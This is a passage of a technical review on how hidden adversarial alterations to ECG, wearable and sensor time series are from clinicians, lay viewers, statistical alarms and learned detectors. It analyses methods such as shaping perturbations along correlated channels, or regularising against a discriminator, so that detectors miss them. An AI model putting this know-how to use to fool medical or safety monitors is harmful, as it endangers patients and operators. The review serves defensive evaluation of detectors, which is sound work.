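More channels also mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose a viewer has a $d'$ of 2 for the altered channel and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. If that is the only channel on screen, they catch the change 64% of the time. With 23 independent channels and no hint where to look, they must be much stricter with each one to keep the overall rate at 5%, and they spot the altered channel only about 20% of the time. But real channels aren't independent, and a viewer who knows that two ankle sensors should move together might notice a mismatch that isn't visible in either trace alone. The viewing studies of adversarial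 ECGs that report numbers all used single-channel recordings, so they don't show which effect is larger.

Expertise can help or hinder. Han and colleagues point out that people classify ECGs by coarse features, such as the interval between spikes. A cardiologist used to reading those intervals may pay little attention to a wobble elsewhere in the trace, while a lay viewer who compares the shapes of the original and altered traces may notice it immediately. Experts can also struggle with an unfamiliar display. Wessell's plots showed single heartbeats, and one of his readers told him that physicians have very little experience with those.

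### Clinicians and crowd workers

Han and colleagues ran a side-by-side test with two clinicians, one specialising in medicine and the other in the heart's electrical activity. The test used 100 pairs of traces for a standard PGD attack and 100 for a version that smooths the perturbation by averaging it over neighbouring readings. The clinicians picked the altered trace in 95% of the PGD pairs and 62% of the smooth ones, corresponding to $d'$ values of 2.33 and 0.43.

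*Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2019 preprint; published in *Nature Medicine*, 2020) calls the smooth alterations indistinguishable from the originals. That is too strong, because the clinicians could tell them apart, though not reliably. The heart specialist scored 65% and the medicine specialist 59%. If each judged all 100 pairs, someone guessing would get at least 65 right about once in 570 attempts and at least 59 about once in 23. These results come from the preprint.

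The large drop from 95% to 62% supports Pialla's position on shape, at least for ECGs. But averaging neighbouring readings also shrinks any change that flips rapidly up and down. The smooth perturbations may therefore have had less energy as well as a less conspicuous shape, and the test can't separate the effects of the two.

Chen and colleagues made three altered versions of each ECG, minimising the squared L2 norm in one, a smoothness measure in another, and a combination of the two in the third. They recruited 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each set, participants saw an original with two of its altered versions and chose the one closer to the original. There were 600 sets for each of the three comparisons and five votes per set, or 9,000 votes in total.

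| Comparison | Winner | Sets won | Sets decided 5–0 or 4–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth against L2 | Smooth | 81% | 69% |
| Combined against L2 | Combined | 84% | 73% |
| Smooth against combined | Smooth | 60% | 48% |

If everyone had guessed, about 37.5% of the sets would have ended 5–0 or 4–1. Participants clearly agreed that the L2 version looked worse, but agreed much less about the other two. Greater size probably doesn't explain this, because the L2 attack was the one designed to keep the perturbation energy low. This is the best evidence so far that a perturbation's shape matters to viewers independently of its size.

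The votes only rank the traces in each set, so the winning trace could still have been plainly altered. No participant had to decide whether a trace was genuine. The sample of viewers is also small, because the 9,000 votes came from just 57 people, at about 158 each.

Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people ranked line plots by similarity. Measures based on dynamic time warping (DTW) matched those rankings better than Euclidean distance did. This is more relevant to stealth than DTW's record in classifying recordings, although people can judge two plots similar and still notice a difference between them.

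Chen and colleagues also asked three cardiologists to diagnose 48 shuffled ECGs, 12 originals and 36 altered versions. The cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, even the L2 versions, which the crowd workers had found clearly worse. Because every attack got a perfect score, the diagnosis test can't be used to compare them.

The cardiologists saw some of the changes but thought that instrument noise might have caused them, so a person can notice a change without suspecting an attack. An attacker may need only to avoid suspicion, but a researcher who calls a change imperceptible is claiming that nobody sees it.

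Han and colleagues' results show a similar gap. Their two clinicians also judged whether 250 ECGs altered by the smooth attack belonged to the same diagnostic class as their originals, and on average said yes for 246.5 of them (98.6%). Yet the same clinicians could pick out the attack's traces more often than chance.

More recent evidence from clinicians is limited. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found their alterations clinically plausible, but do not say how many cardiologists took part or give any rates.

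### Which distance matches what people see?

Wessell wanted to find which distance function best approximates human perception. He ran the same kind of C&W-based attack minimising L2, L-infinity, the Wasserstein distance, and four mixtures of L2 and Wasserstein. The Wasserstein distance comes from comparing probability distributions, where it measures the work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if they were piles of earth.

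To make the comparison fair, he took examples from settings where each attack succeeded 90–95% of the time, but accepted about 70% on one model that was harder to fool. The heartbeats came from two public datasets, ECG200 and ECG5000, and the attacks targeted three types of network. The readers saw each heartbeat alone, as a plain black line. The $d'$ values below use the readers' false-alarm rate of 48.7% on the natural heartbeats.

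| Distance minimised | Called computer-generated | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 60.0% | 0.29 |
| L-infinity | 56.9% | 0.21 |
| Mixture, 10% Wasserstein | 57.8% | 0.23 |
| Mixture, 25% Wasserstein | 55.7% | 0.18 |
| Mixture, 75% Wasserstein | 56.7% | 0.20 |
| Mixture, 90% Wasserstein | 55.0% | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein | 54.2% | 0.14 |

The Wasserstein attack fooled the readers most often and the L2 attack least often, but the gap is under six percentage points. Wessell found no significant differences and describes the evidence for Wasserstein as limited at best. He gives a "confidence level" of 0.2 for the difference between the two. He probably means a p-value, since recalculating from his table gives one of about 0.19, which means a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

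All the $d'$ values are also very uncertain because there were only 13 natural heartbeats. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 95% interval for L2 runs from about −0.05 to 0.62. The readers might have been unable to spot these alterations, or they might have been better at it than Han's clinicians were with the smooth attack.

The way Wasserstein distance is calculated is another reason to doubt that it matches perception. Wessell's version keeps a running total of the change from the start of the recording and adds up the absolute values of that total. In the four-shape example, the jitter keeps cancelling itself out and scores 5, while the step, with the same energy, scores 180. Minimising this distance therefore discourages level shifts much more than fast oscillations, whereas Chen and colleagues' viewers preferred smooth changes. The conflict may arise because the two tasks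 differ, as readers who never see the original may have trouble recognising jitter as foreign. But the differences in the thesis could easily be due to chance, so there may be no conflict.

The task affects which attack seems stealthiest. Wessell compared plots of altered versions of one heartbeat with the original and judged the L2 version the most similar, but his readers, who did not see the originals, caught L2 attacks most often. He suggests that a future study also show readers the original and ask how much manipulation the altered version needed. That would reduce the guesswork, but it would no longer measure what a doctor would notice without the original.

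### The camouflage coefficient

Wang and colleagues take a different approach to perception in their paper on the TSFool attack. They argue that an altered recording is well hidden if it looks like a typical member of its true class, even if another alteration would have been smaller. Their camouflage coefficient, for a recording $x^*$ that belongs to class $i$ and that the model assigns to class $j$, is

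$$\mathcal{C}(x^*) = \frac{\|x^* - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x^* - m_j\| / d_j}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average of the test recordings in class $i$, and $d_i$ is their average distance from $m_i$. Dividing by $d_i$ and $d_j$ accounts for one class varying more than the other.

Suppose an attacker alters a normal heartbeat so that a model reads it as a heart attack. The altered recording lies 3 units from the average normal heartbeat and 5 units from the average heart-attack recording. Recordings in each class typically lie 4 units from their own class's average, so the coefficient is (3/4)/(5/4) = 0.6. A lower value means better camouflage. Above 1, the recording is closer to the wrong class than to its original class, relative to each class's typical distance. Wang and colleagues consider such an attack a partial failure because the model's answer is no longer surprising.

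The formula doesn't include the original recording. If an attacker replaced a heartbeat with the average of its class and the model still misclassified it, the coefficient would be 0, even though every reading might have changed. A tiny change to an unusual heartbeat could score above 1 because the heartbeat was already unlike the rest of its class. A doctor who has the patient's earlier ECGs might easily spot a replacement that scores a perfect 0.

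The score also depends on which recordings the attacker picks. TSFool alters only recordings it selects, while the other attacks in the paper's main comparison alter every test recording. When Wang and colleagues ran the other attacks on the recordings TSFool had selected, PGD's average coefficient fell from 0.99 to 0.87 and FGSM's from 1.08 to 0.90.

Class averages are meaningful for heartbeats that line up in time, but much less so for the activity recogniser's windows, which can begin at any point in a stride. Averaging many such windows gives a nearly flat line. If two activities had the same flat average, the distances to $m_i$ and $m_j$ would cancel, and the coefficient would be $d_j/d_i$ whatever the attacker did.

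Wang and colleagues checked the coefficient against human judgement by showing heartbeats from ECG200 to 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60. In each of the first part's seven questions, the volunteers saw one altered heartbeat drawn in red over two sets of blue recordings, one set from its true class and one from the class the model had predicted. They picked the set that the red line fitted better.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
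|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 20 | 13 | 55 | 37 | 47 | 55 | 31 |
| Model's class | 41 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 8 | 28 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The true class won five of the seven questions. If each question were a coin toss, five or more wins would happen about 23% of the time (29 in 128). The two losses were heavy, while the win on question 7 was by only three votes. All 65 people looked at the same seven heartbeats, so the vote total of 258 to 164 is weaker evidence than it appears. More volunteers would give a more precise measure of how people see those seven heartbeats but reveal little about how they would see others.

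The second part had a clearer result. Each of its seven questions compared a TSFool heartbeat with a PGD heartbeat made from the same original, this time against the true class only. Most volunteers chose the TSFool heartbeat in all seven, with 51 to 60 of the 65 votes each time. Random voting would do that less than 1% of the time. The volunteers' choices agreed with the coefficient, which on this dataset averaged 0.63 for TSFool and 0.97 for PGD.

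The volunteers would probably have agreed with a simple measure of perturbation size as well. Across the paper's ten single-channel datasets, PGD's average perturbation was 22.7% of the data's range and TSFool's was 4.6%. On ECG200, PGD's altered recordings were nearly twice as far from their originals under DTW as TSFool's. The volunteers may just have preferred the less altered heartbeat. Comparing alterations of equal size but different coefficients would show whether size explains their choices.

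Neither part tested whether people notice tampering. The volunteers judged which class a heartbeat resembled, with the altered line already marked in red. They never had to tell altered heartbeats from unaltered ones, so the study has no false-alarm rate and no $d'$. It also has no baseline for resemblance, because nobody checked how often these volunteers would match an unaltered heartbeat to its true class. If they did so only five times in seven, the first part would mean that the attack had not reduced resemblance, but if they did so every time, the two heavy losses would be evidence that it had.

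## Statistical detectors and the distance that matters to them

Classical statistical alarms respond to how unusual a change is, given how much each channel normally varies and how closely the channels move together.

### Checking readings against a forecast

A residual check has five steps:

1. A model forecasts the next reading of every channel from the readings so far.
2. The detector subtracts the forecast from the reported readings. The difference is the residual $r$, with one number per channel.
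3. Engineers estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the residuals from normal data. Its diagonal holds each channel's variance, and the other entries show how pairs of channels vary together.
4. The detector computes a score, the squared whitened distance $m^2 = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r$.
5. It raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

Whitening means rescaling and recombining the channels so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The score is the sum of the squared whitened values. With one channel, the score is the residual divided by its standard deviation, then squared.

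If the residuals are Gaussian and $\Sigma$ is correct, the scores of clean readings follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per channel. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is then 5.99 for two channels and 35.2 for 23 channels.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) uses a Kalman filter, the standard forecaster for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Its residual covariance $\Sigma$ is the sum of the forecast's uncertainty and the sensor noise. A better forecast shrinks the first term, so the same alteration gets a higher score.

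A perturbation doesn't always shift the residuals by its own size, because the altered readings also feed into the next forecast. Suppose a channel's forecast is 0.9 times its last reading, and an attacker adds 1 to every reading from some moment on. The first residual rises by 1 and all later ones by 0.1. To predict what a detector will do, we need the whitened distance of the shift in the residuals, which can be much smaller than that of the perturbation. The shifts in the examples below are all shifts in the residuals.

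### Three changes of equal energy

Suppose two sensors on the same ankle have residuals with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. An attacker could shift both residuals by 0.5 in the same direction, shift one of them by 0.707, or shift both by 0.5 in opposite directions. All three shifts have an energy of 0.5.

The detector responds more strongly to a shift in the difference between the two residuals than to an equal shift in their sum, because the difference has a variance of only 0.1 and the sum has a variance of 3.9. Moving both sensors together shifts the sum by 1 and leaves the difference unchanged, which gives a squared whitened distance of 1/3.9, or 0.26. Moving them in opposite directions shifts the difference by 1, more than three of its standard deviations, and gives a squared distance of 1/0.1, or 10. Moving one sensor shifts both the sum and the difference by 0.707 and gives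 a squared distance of 5.1.

| Change | Squared whitened distance | Largest possible gap | Caught by chi-square test | Caught by best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 0.26 | 0.20 | 7% | 13% |
| One alone | 5.1 | 0.74 | 51% | 73% |
| Opposite directions | 10 | 0.89 | 82% | 94% |

The last two columns assume a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chi-square test barely does better than chance when both sensors move together, but it detects the change about four times in five when they move in opposite directions.

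The best possible test is one designed for the exact shift that the attacker made. For a Gaussian shift, its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most

$$2\,\Phi(m/2) - 1$$

whatever the threshold. This is the "largest possible gap" in the table. The whitened distance $m$ of the shift is also the $d'$ of this ideal test, so detectors and viewers can share a scale. The three changes have a $d'$ of 0.51, 2.3 and 3.2. For comparison, the two clinicians who compared smoothly altered ECGs with the originals had a $d'$ of 0.43.

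Separate alarms for the two sensors would miss this distinction. Each sensor's residual shifts by 0.5 whether the two move together or apart, so each alarm fires equally often in both cases.

### Spread out or concentrated

Even when channels are uncorrelated, detectors can respond differently to changes with the same whitened distance. Suppose the activity recogniser's 23 channels had independent residuals with variance 1. Shifting every channel by 0.5 gives a squared whitened distance of 23 × 0.25 = 5.75, and so does shifting a single channel by about 2.4. Both changes provide the same evidence to a joint test, but not to other alarms.

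The table compares four alarms, each with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Putting a separate two-sided alarm on each channel at three standard deviations gives this rate.

| Alarm | 0.5 on all 23 channels | 2.4 on one channel |
|---|---|---|
| Separate three-sigma alarms | 14% | 32% |
| Chi-square test on all channels | 23% | 23% |
| Alarm on the average of the channels | 70% | 9% |
| Best possible test for that change | 80% | 80% |

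Separate alarms on each channel catch the concentrated change more than twice as often as the spread-out one. An alarm on the average catches the spread-out change more often, if all the channels shift in the same direction. Whether concentrating a change makes it stealthy therefore depends on the detector. The single-sensor preprint's claim about a larger statistical footprint would hold for the alarm on the average but not for the separate alarms. Per-channel budgets mainly restrict changes that separate alarms would catch.

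The chi-square test is also much weaker than the best possible test, at 23% against 80%. It has to allow for shifts in every direction, including the many the attacker didn't choose, and this weakens it more as the number of channels grows.

### Adding evidence over time

The same problem arises over time. Suppose one channel's residual shifts by 0.14 standard deviations and stays there for all 500 readings of a window. The squared whitened distance over the window is 500 × 0.14² ≈ 10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector that sums the squared residuals and applies a chi-square threshold catches this shift only 9% of the time. A detector that averages the residuals and then checks the average catches it 89% of the time. The first detector does worse because squaring discards the sign of each residual, and the constant sign is the main evidence of a small lasting shift.

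In *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, Zhou and Hu (2026) study the chi-square test in continuous time. They show that as the test divides a fixed period into ever shorter steps, it ends up measuring only how jagged the residual is, which a steady drift does not affect.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps the sign. It maintains two running totals, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

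$$C_t^+ = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + y_t - k) \qquad C_t^- = \max(0,\; C_{t-1}^- - y_t - k)$$

Here $y_t$ is the residual measured in standard deviations. The test raises an alarm when either total passes a limit $h$. Subtracting $k$ at every step keeps the totals near zero on clean data. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift the engineer wants to detect quickly.

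With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, a lasting shift of one standard deviation adds an average of 0.5 per step to the upper total, so the total should reach the limit in about ten steps. The statistics-software vendor SigmaXL calculates an average of 10.4 steps, and 465 steps between false alarms on clean data. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of 370 steps between false alarms for a plain three-sigma alarm. That alarm would take about 44 steps to catch the same shift, so CUSUM catches this shift about four times as fast and gives fewer false alarms.

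These settings come from factory quality control, where a step may be an hour. At 50 readings a second, 465 steps is 9.3 seconds, so a wearable would need a much higher limit and would take longer to detect anything.

CUSUM also misses shifts much smaller than the one it was designed for. With $k = 0.5$ and a shift of 0.14, the upper total falls by an average of 0.36 per step, so it keeps returning to zero. Setting $k$ to 0.07 would fix this but would slow the response to large shifts.

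Comparing two detectors also requires setting both to the same false-alarm rate. For this reason, *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives methods for tuning chi-square and CUSUM detectors to a chosen rate.

### A limit on every detector

An attack that evades a chi-square test may be obvious to CUSUM, so a claim of stealth based on one detector can fail as soon as the defender changes it. Control engineers have a definition that avoids this problem. It compares the distribution of what the defender receives under attack, $Q$, with the distribution of clean data, $P$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

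$$\text{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log \frac{q(r)}{p(r)}\right]$$

Here $q$ and $p$ are the two probability densities. The logarithm measures how strongly a residual indicates an attack, and the divergence is the average of this logarithm when an attack is present. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

For a Gaussian residual whose mean moves from 0 to $\delta$ while its covariance stays the same, the logarithm works out as

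$$\log \frac{q(r)}{p(r)} = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} r - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

Under attack the average of $r$ is $\delta$, so the first term averages $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$ and

$$\text{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta = \tfrac{1}{2} m^2$$

The divergence is half the squared whitened distance. For the two ankle sensors, this gives 0.13 when they move together, 2.6 when one moves alone and 5 when they move apart.

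The divergence puts a limit on every detector, including ones that nobody has built yet. As *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) sets out, the gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate can't exceed

$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-\text{KL}}}$$

This limit holds for any pair of distributions, but it can be loose. It gives 0.35, 0.96 and 0.997 for the three changes, while the exact limits are 0.20, 0.74 and 0.89. The divergence can therefore show that a change is hard to detect, but a limit near 1 doesn't mean that a particular detector will detect the change.

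### Evidence per step and evidence in total

Bai and colleagues proposed a graded version of this idea. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess. It is $\epsilon$-stealthy if, for any detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level, the false-alarm probability falls no faster than about $e^{-\epsilon k}$ as the number of steps $k$ grows. A larger $\epsilon$ therefore means a less stealthy attack. They prove that strict stealth requires zero divergence, and that $\epsilon$-stealth requires a long-run divergence per step of at most $\epsilon$. For ergodic data, whose long-run averages converge, the latter condition is also sufficient.

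They also show that the divergence per step has two parts. One measures how far each residual's distribution departs from normal, and the other measures how well past residuals predict the next one. Clean residuals from a correct model are independent over time. If an alteration gave each residual a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one but kept its usual variance, every residual would look normal by itself, and a chi-square check at each step would not detect the alteration. The divergence would still be 0.14 per step, slightly more than when the two ankle sensors move together.

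Bai and colleagues analyse an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a machine, rather than one who edits sensor readings. Their definition also applies to edited readings because it refers only to the measurements the defender receives, but their results on how much damage an attack can do may not apply without changes.

An attack with a small divergence per step can still be easy to detect if it lasts. Shifting both ankle sensors together for 20 independent steps gives as much total evidence as shifting one alone for one step. After 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 readings a second, a test designed for the joint shift could detect it 95% of the time with a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%. The attack would still count as 0.13-stealthy under the per-step definition.

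*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) makes this objection and proposes a stricter condition, which limits the total divergence at all times:

$$\text{KL} \le \log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

Limiting the total divergence ensures that no detector beats a random guess by more than $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.01, so any constant shift in the residuals will eventually exceed it. The limit is stricter than necessary. For $\epsilon = 0.2$, it is 0.04, which rules out moving both ankle sensors together for a single step, even though no detector could use that step to beat a random guess by more than 0.20.

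For a recording of fixed length, it seems better to report the total KL divergence, because it covers everything the detector could use. A per-step figure suits a system that runs indefinitely, but readers need the duration to interpret it. The use of KL divergence is less disputed. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) also uses it, and cites earlier work that applied it to both control and state estimation.

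### Likelihood in partially observed systems

Zhou and Hu arrive at a very similar measure by another route. They study systems in which neither the operator nor the attacker sees the true state, only noisy readings of it. Their stealth score is the average log-likelihood ratio of the residuals over the whole attack, which they show to be

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^T b_t^\top\, \Sigma_W^{-1}\, b_t \; dt$$

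where $b_t$ is the drift that the attack adds to the residual and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the sensor noise. This is half the squared whitened distance again, added up over continuous time, and it equals the KL divergence between the attacked and clean residual paths. A higher "stealthiness" score in this paper means that the attack is easier to detect.

The score is a total, like the stricter 2022 condition, but not a hard limit. Zhou and Hu weigh it against the harm done, so it can grow as large as the attacker is willing to accept. It is also an average over possible runs, so an attack with a low score can still be conspicuous on some runs.

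Zhou and Hu find that, in their model with constant dynamics, a change fixed in advance and made only to the readings always leaves some trace in the residuals, but a disturbance to the physical state combined with a matching change to the readings may leave none. An adversarial example belongs to the first group because it changes only the recording. However, the result guarantees only that the distribution of the residuals changes, and that change could still be far too faint for any alarm to catch in time.

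Zhou and Hu's simulations don't include a detector with a false-alarm rate. The log-likelihood ratio assumes the attack is known, while a real defender would first have to estimate it from the data. They describe a test that does this but leave its numerical study to future work.

### Stealth against one detector

Other papers define stealth by whether a particular alarm goes off. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which always keep the score at or below the threshold, from hidden attacks, which may raise alarms but no more often than false alarms normally occur. The paper cites earlier results that hidden attacks can push a system arbitrarily far from its proper state unless the defender adds another check.

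*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) defines stealth using a tolerance region. An attack is stealthy if the deviation it causes in each component of the state estimate, such as a position or a velocity, stays within a limit derived from the detector's threshold. The limits apply to each component separately, so the definition does not account for correlations between components. If it were applied to the two ankle sensors with a limit of 0.5 each, moving them together and moving them apart would count as equally stealthy, although moving them apart gives 39 times as much evidence.

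Their experiment also shows how little such a definition guarantees. They simulated a drone that combines satellite positioning, a laser scanner (LiDAR), motion sensors and a barometer, with chi-square checks at the 5% level on the satellite and LiDAR data. Attacks of two strengths visibly bent the drone's path without setting off either check. Tian and colleagues then added small changes to the drone's control commands and tested whether each suspect sensor's readings stayed within the range that the trusted sensors allowed.

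| Attack strength | Satellite attack exposed after | LiDAR attack exposed after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| 0.9 | 0.7 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

A different check therefore took less than five seconds to detect an attack that met the definition of stealth. But that check needs sensors that the attacker can't reach, and the paper doesn't report its false alarm rate.

It is odd that the first checks raised no alarms. The attack lasted 100 seconds at ten steps a second, so a check with a 5% false-alarm rate should have gone off about 50 times even without an attack. If the thresholds were set at that level, a defender counting alarms would have noticed that they had stopped. More likely, the simulated noise was smaller than the thresholds assumed, which would make the checks less sensitive than the 5% level suggests. The paper also assumes that the detector outputs look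 suspicious as soon as the attack begins and starts the second check then, so its detection times leave out the time needed to become suspicious.

Engineers can test tolerance regions directly, without assuming a distribution for the noise, and the test shows whether the installed alarm would go off. But the result applies only to that alarm and that threshold.

### Adding a physical law

A defender can also make undetected changes less harmful by checking something besides the forecast. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on six years of data from Melbourne's pedestrian counters. Only 58 counters were usable, covering 1.18% of the walkable street segments, so the researchers built a "digital twin", a model that estimates the flow on every street and corrects its estimates as new counts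 arrive.

Their score adds a second term to the squared whitened distance:

$$z = r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r + \lambda\,\|c\|^2$$

Here $c$ measures how far the estimated flows violate conservation, which requires that people who walk into a junction also walk out. The model learns an allowance for those who enter or leave through doors, stations and car parks. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the violation counts.

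To measure the benefit of the conservation law, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues searched for the undetected alteration that most distorted the estimated flows, with and without the law. They define the attack margin as the proportion by which the law reduces this worst-case distortion. The thresholds gave both detectors the same false-alarm rate.

| Counters under attack | Attack margin |
|---|---|
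| 1 of 58 | 0.54 |
| 5 of 58 | 0.39 |
| 20 of 58 | 0.19 |

With one counter, the worst undetected alteration misplaced 9.4% of the city's foot traffic without the conservation law and 4.3% with it. With 20 counters, it misplaced 62.8% without the law, and the law reduced that by about 12 percentage points. An attacker with many counters can invent a flow that nearly obeys conservation, so the law rules out less of what they want to do.

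The law has to match the real streets. Replacing the street map with a graph that linked nearby places cut the margin for five counters from 0.39 to 0.09, although the detector still caught simple attacks almost as well. Both the model's training and the detector contribute to the margin, which was 0.15 when the law affected only the training and 0.21 when it affected only the detector.

The paper also reports the share of independent flow patterns that the law excludes from the attacker's options. This share is at most 41% whether the attacker holds one counter or 20, even though the margin falls by almost two-thirds over that range. Most of the patterns involve only streets without counters and would leave every reading unchanged, so the share is of little use for judging real attacks.

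The search may not have found the worst alteration. The researchers expect a better search to lower the margin, but the margin compares two search results, either of which could be too low, so the true margin could be higher or lower than the reported one.

The paper also measured how long detection took when an attacker controlled five counters. These are median delays:

| Detector | 30-day ramp | Coordinated change | Change optimised against the detector |
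|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 124 hours | 152 hours | not within a week |
| Twin without the law | 88 hours | 95 hours | not within a week |
| Twin with the law | 79 hours | 31 hours | 64 hours |

The detectors flagged 1.1% of clean hours, so if false alarms were independent, the median wait for one would be about 63 hours even without an attack. The wait would be longer if false alarms clustered, but the paper doesn't report the actual figure. Most of the delays in the table are longer than 63 hours, and only the 31-hour delay is clearly shorter. The 64-hour delay for the optimised change may therefore be little more than the wait for the next false alarm.

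CUSUM is meant to catch small lasting shifts, but it failed to detect 48% of the slow ramps within a week, compared with 26% for the twin with the law. The neural detectors also did better than CUSUM. Pedestrian counts change with the hour, the weather and the season, and a cumulative sum adds up forecasting errors along with any attack.

### What the theory assumes

The formula that equates divergence with half the squared whitened distance holds only if the noise is Gaussian, the covariance is right and the forecasting model is correct. All three conditions can fail with real sensors.

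Small errors in the covariance matter most in the directions where the detector is most sensitive. Suppose the true correlation between the two ankle sensors is 0.90 but the detector is set to 0.95. The chi-square test's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 13%, because in normal data the difference between the sensors has twice the variance the detector is set for. Correcting the covariance reduces the squared whitened distance of the perturbation that moves the two readings apart from 10 to 5.

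With 23 channels there are 253 correlations to estimate, and they may change with the wearer's activity. A detector that uses one covariance for both running and lying down would probably be too sensitive during one and not sensitive enough during the other.

Non-Gaussian noise makes thresholds unreliable. In the Melbourne study, a fixed alarm at five standard deviations flagged 0.6% of clean hours. With Gaussian noise, it would have flagged about 0.003%, even if it checked all 58 counters separately. The KL limit on detectors still holds for such data, but computing it requires the actual distributions, which are much harder to estimate than a covariance matrix.

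A forecasting model can also become inaccurate without an attack. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues ran their detectors on the pandemic period, when counts fell by about a factor of ten. The five-sigma alarm flagged 83% of the hours in the first month. An adaptive threshold, which adjusts itself to the recent false-alarm rate, flagged 42% in that month and recovered after 19 days. It might adjust to a lasting attack in the same way, but the study didn't test this.

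Setting any of these thresholds also requires a period of unaltered data. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call this their weakest assumption, since an attacker who reached the calibration data could corrupt the detector before it ran.

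## Learned detectors as a measure of stealth

Residual tests need someone to supply a noise model and a covariance matrix. A neural network can instead learn from recordings what normal data or an attack looks like. But nobody knows in advance which changes the network can detect, so a low detection rate could mean that the change is well hidden or that the detector is poor.

### What a low detection rate means

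The meaning of a low detection rate depends on what the detector was built to do. A discriminator is a classifier trained on examples of attacks. If it misses an attack, that attack doesn't leave the traces that gave away those examples, though it may leave others.

Some detectors model normal data by reconstructing or forecasting each recording and checking the error. A low detection rate can mean that the alteration resembles ordinary variation, or that the model has low error on abnormal data too. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) point out in *ARTA* that a network with enough capacity can reproduce random noise as faithfully as the signal. A network that simply copied its input would have zero error on every recording, so every attack on it would look perfectly stealthy. To rule this out, an experimenter can test the same detector, at the same threshold, on crude corruptions such as strong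 random noise. If it misses those too, its failure to detect an attack is little evidence that the attack is stealthy.

The detector can also be the model under attack, and the attacker alters a recording of a real fault so that the alarm stays off. A low detection rate then means that the attack succeeded, so it isn't independent evidence of stealth. A person or another detector might still notice the fault or the alteration.

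Making a detector more robust can make it a worse test of stealth. Hojjati and Armanfard train a detector alongside a second network, which alters clean recordings to raise their anomaly score. The detector's training minimises

$$A(X) + \gamma\,A(\tilde X)$$

where $A$ is the anomaly score, $\tilde X$ is the altered recording and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. This should reduce false alarms from sensor glitches, which is the aim, but it also teaches the detector to ignore alterations of that kind. A low score from such a detector is weak evidence that nobody touched the recording.

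It is also unclear which alterations the detector learns to ignore. The paper describes them as sparse and local, but its formula favours replacing most of the recording, because it penalises the sum of a mask in which 1 keeps a reading and 0 replaces it with the sensor's average.

### Efficiency and concealability

Sokerin and colleagues use a discriminator to put a number on stealth. Their measures rely on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged recordings that really were altered) with recall (the share of altered recordings that the detector flagged):

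$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Efficiency $E$ is one minus the classifier's F1 score on the altered recordings, and concealability $C$ is one minus the discriminator's F1 score. The harmonic mean of the two, which the paper calls "successfulness", is

$$S = \frac{2EC}{E + C}$$

The experiments covered six single-channel datasets and four classifier architectures (convolutional, recurrent, state-space and transformer), giving 24 pairs. For each classifier, the researchers trained a discriminator of the same architecture. They then ran an iterated form of FGSM with and without a regulariser. The regulariser is an extra term that steers the attack towards recordings the discriminator scores as clean. The sum regulariser adds this term with an adjustable weight, which the harmonic regulariser lacks.

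| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 0.861 | 0.239 | 0.300 |
| Smoothed attack (Pialla's group) | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.570 |
| Harmonic regulariser | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| Sum regulariser | 0.744 | 0.878 | 0.786 |

(Each column is an average over the 24 pairs, so the last one doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

The sum regulariser lowered efficiency by about 0.12 and raised concealability by 0.64. It beat the smoothed attack on 18 of the 24 pairs, tied on one and lost on five. On three of those five, Sokerin and colleagues had relaxed their accuracy requirement for the smoothed attack's discriminator because they couldn't train one that met it, so a weak discriminator may explain those three losses.

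An attacker needs to fool the classifier and escape the discriminator on the same recording, so the rate at which an attack does both would be more useful than the harmonic mean of the separate scores. This joint rate can't be calculated from the scores or their mean. If the sum regulariser's scores were plain success rates, its joint rate could be anywhere from 62% to 74%.

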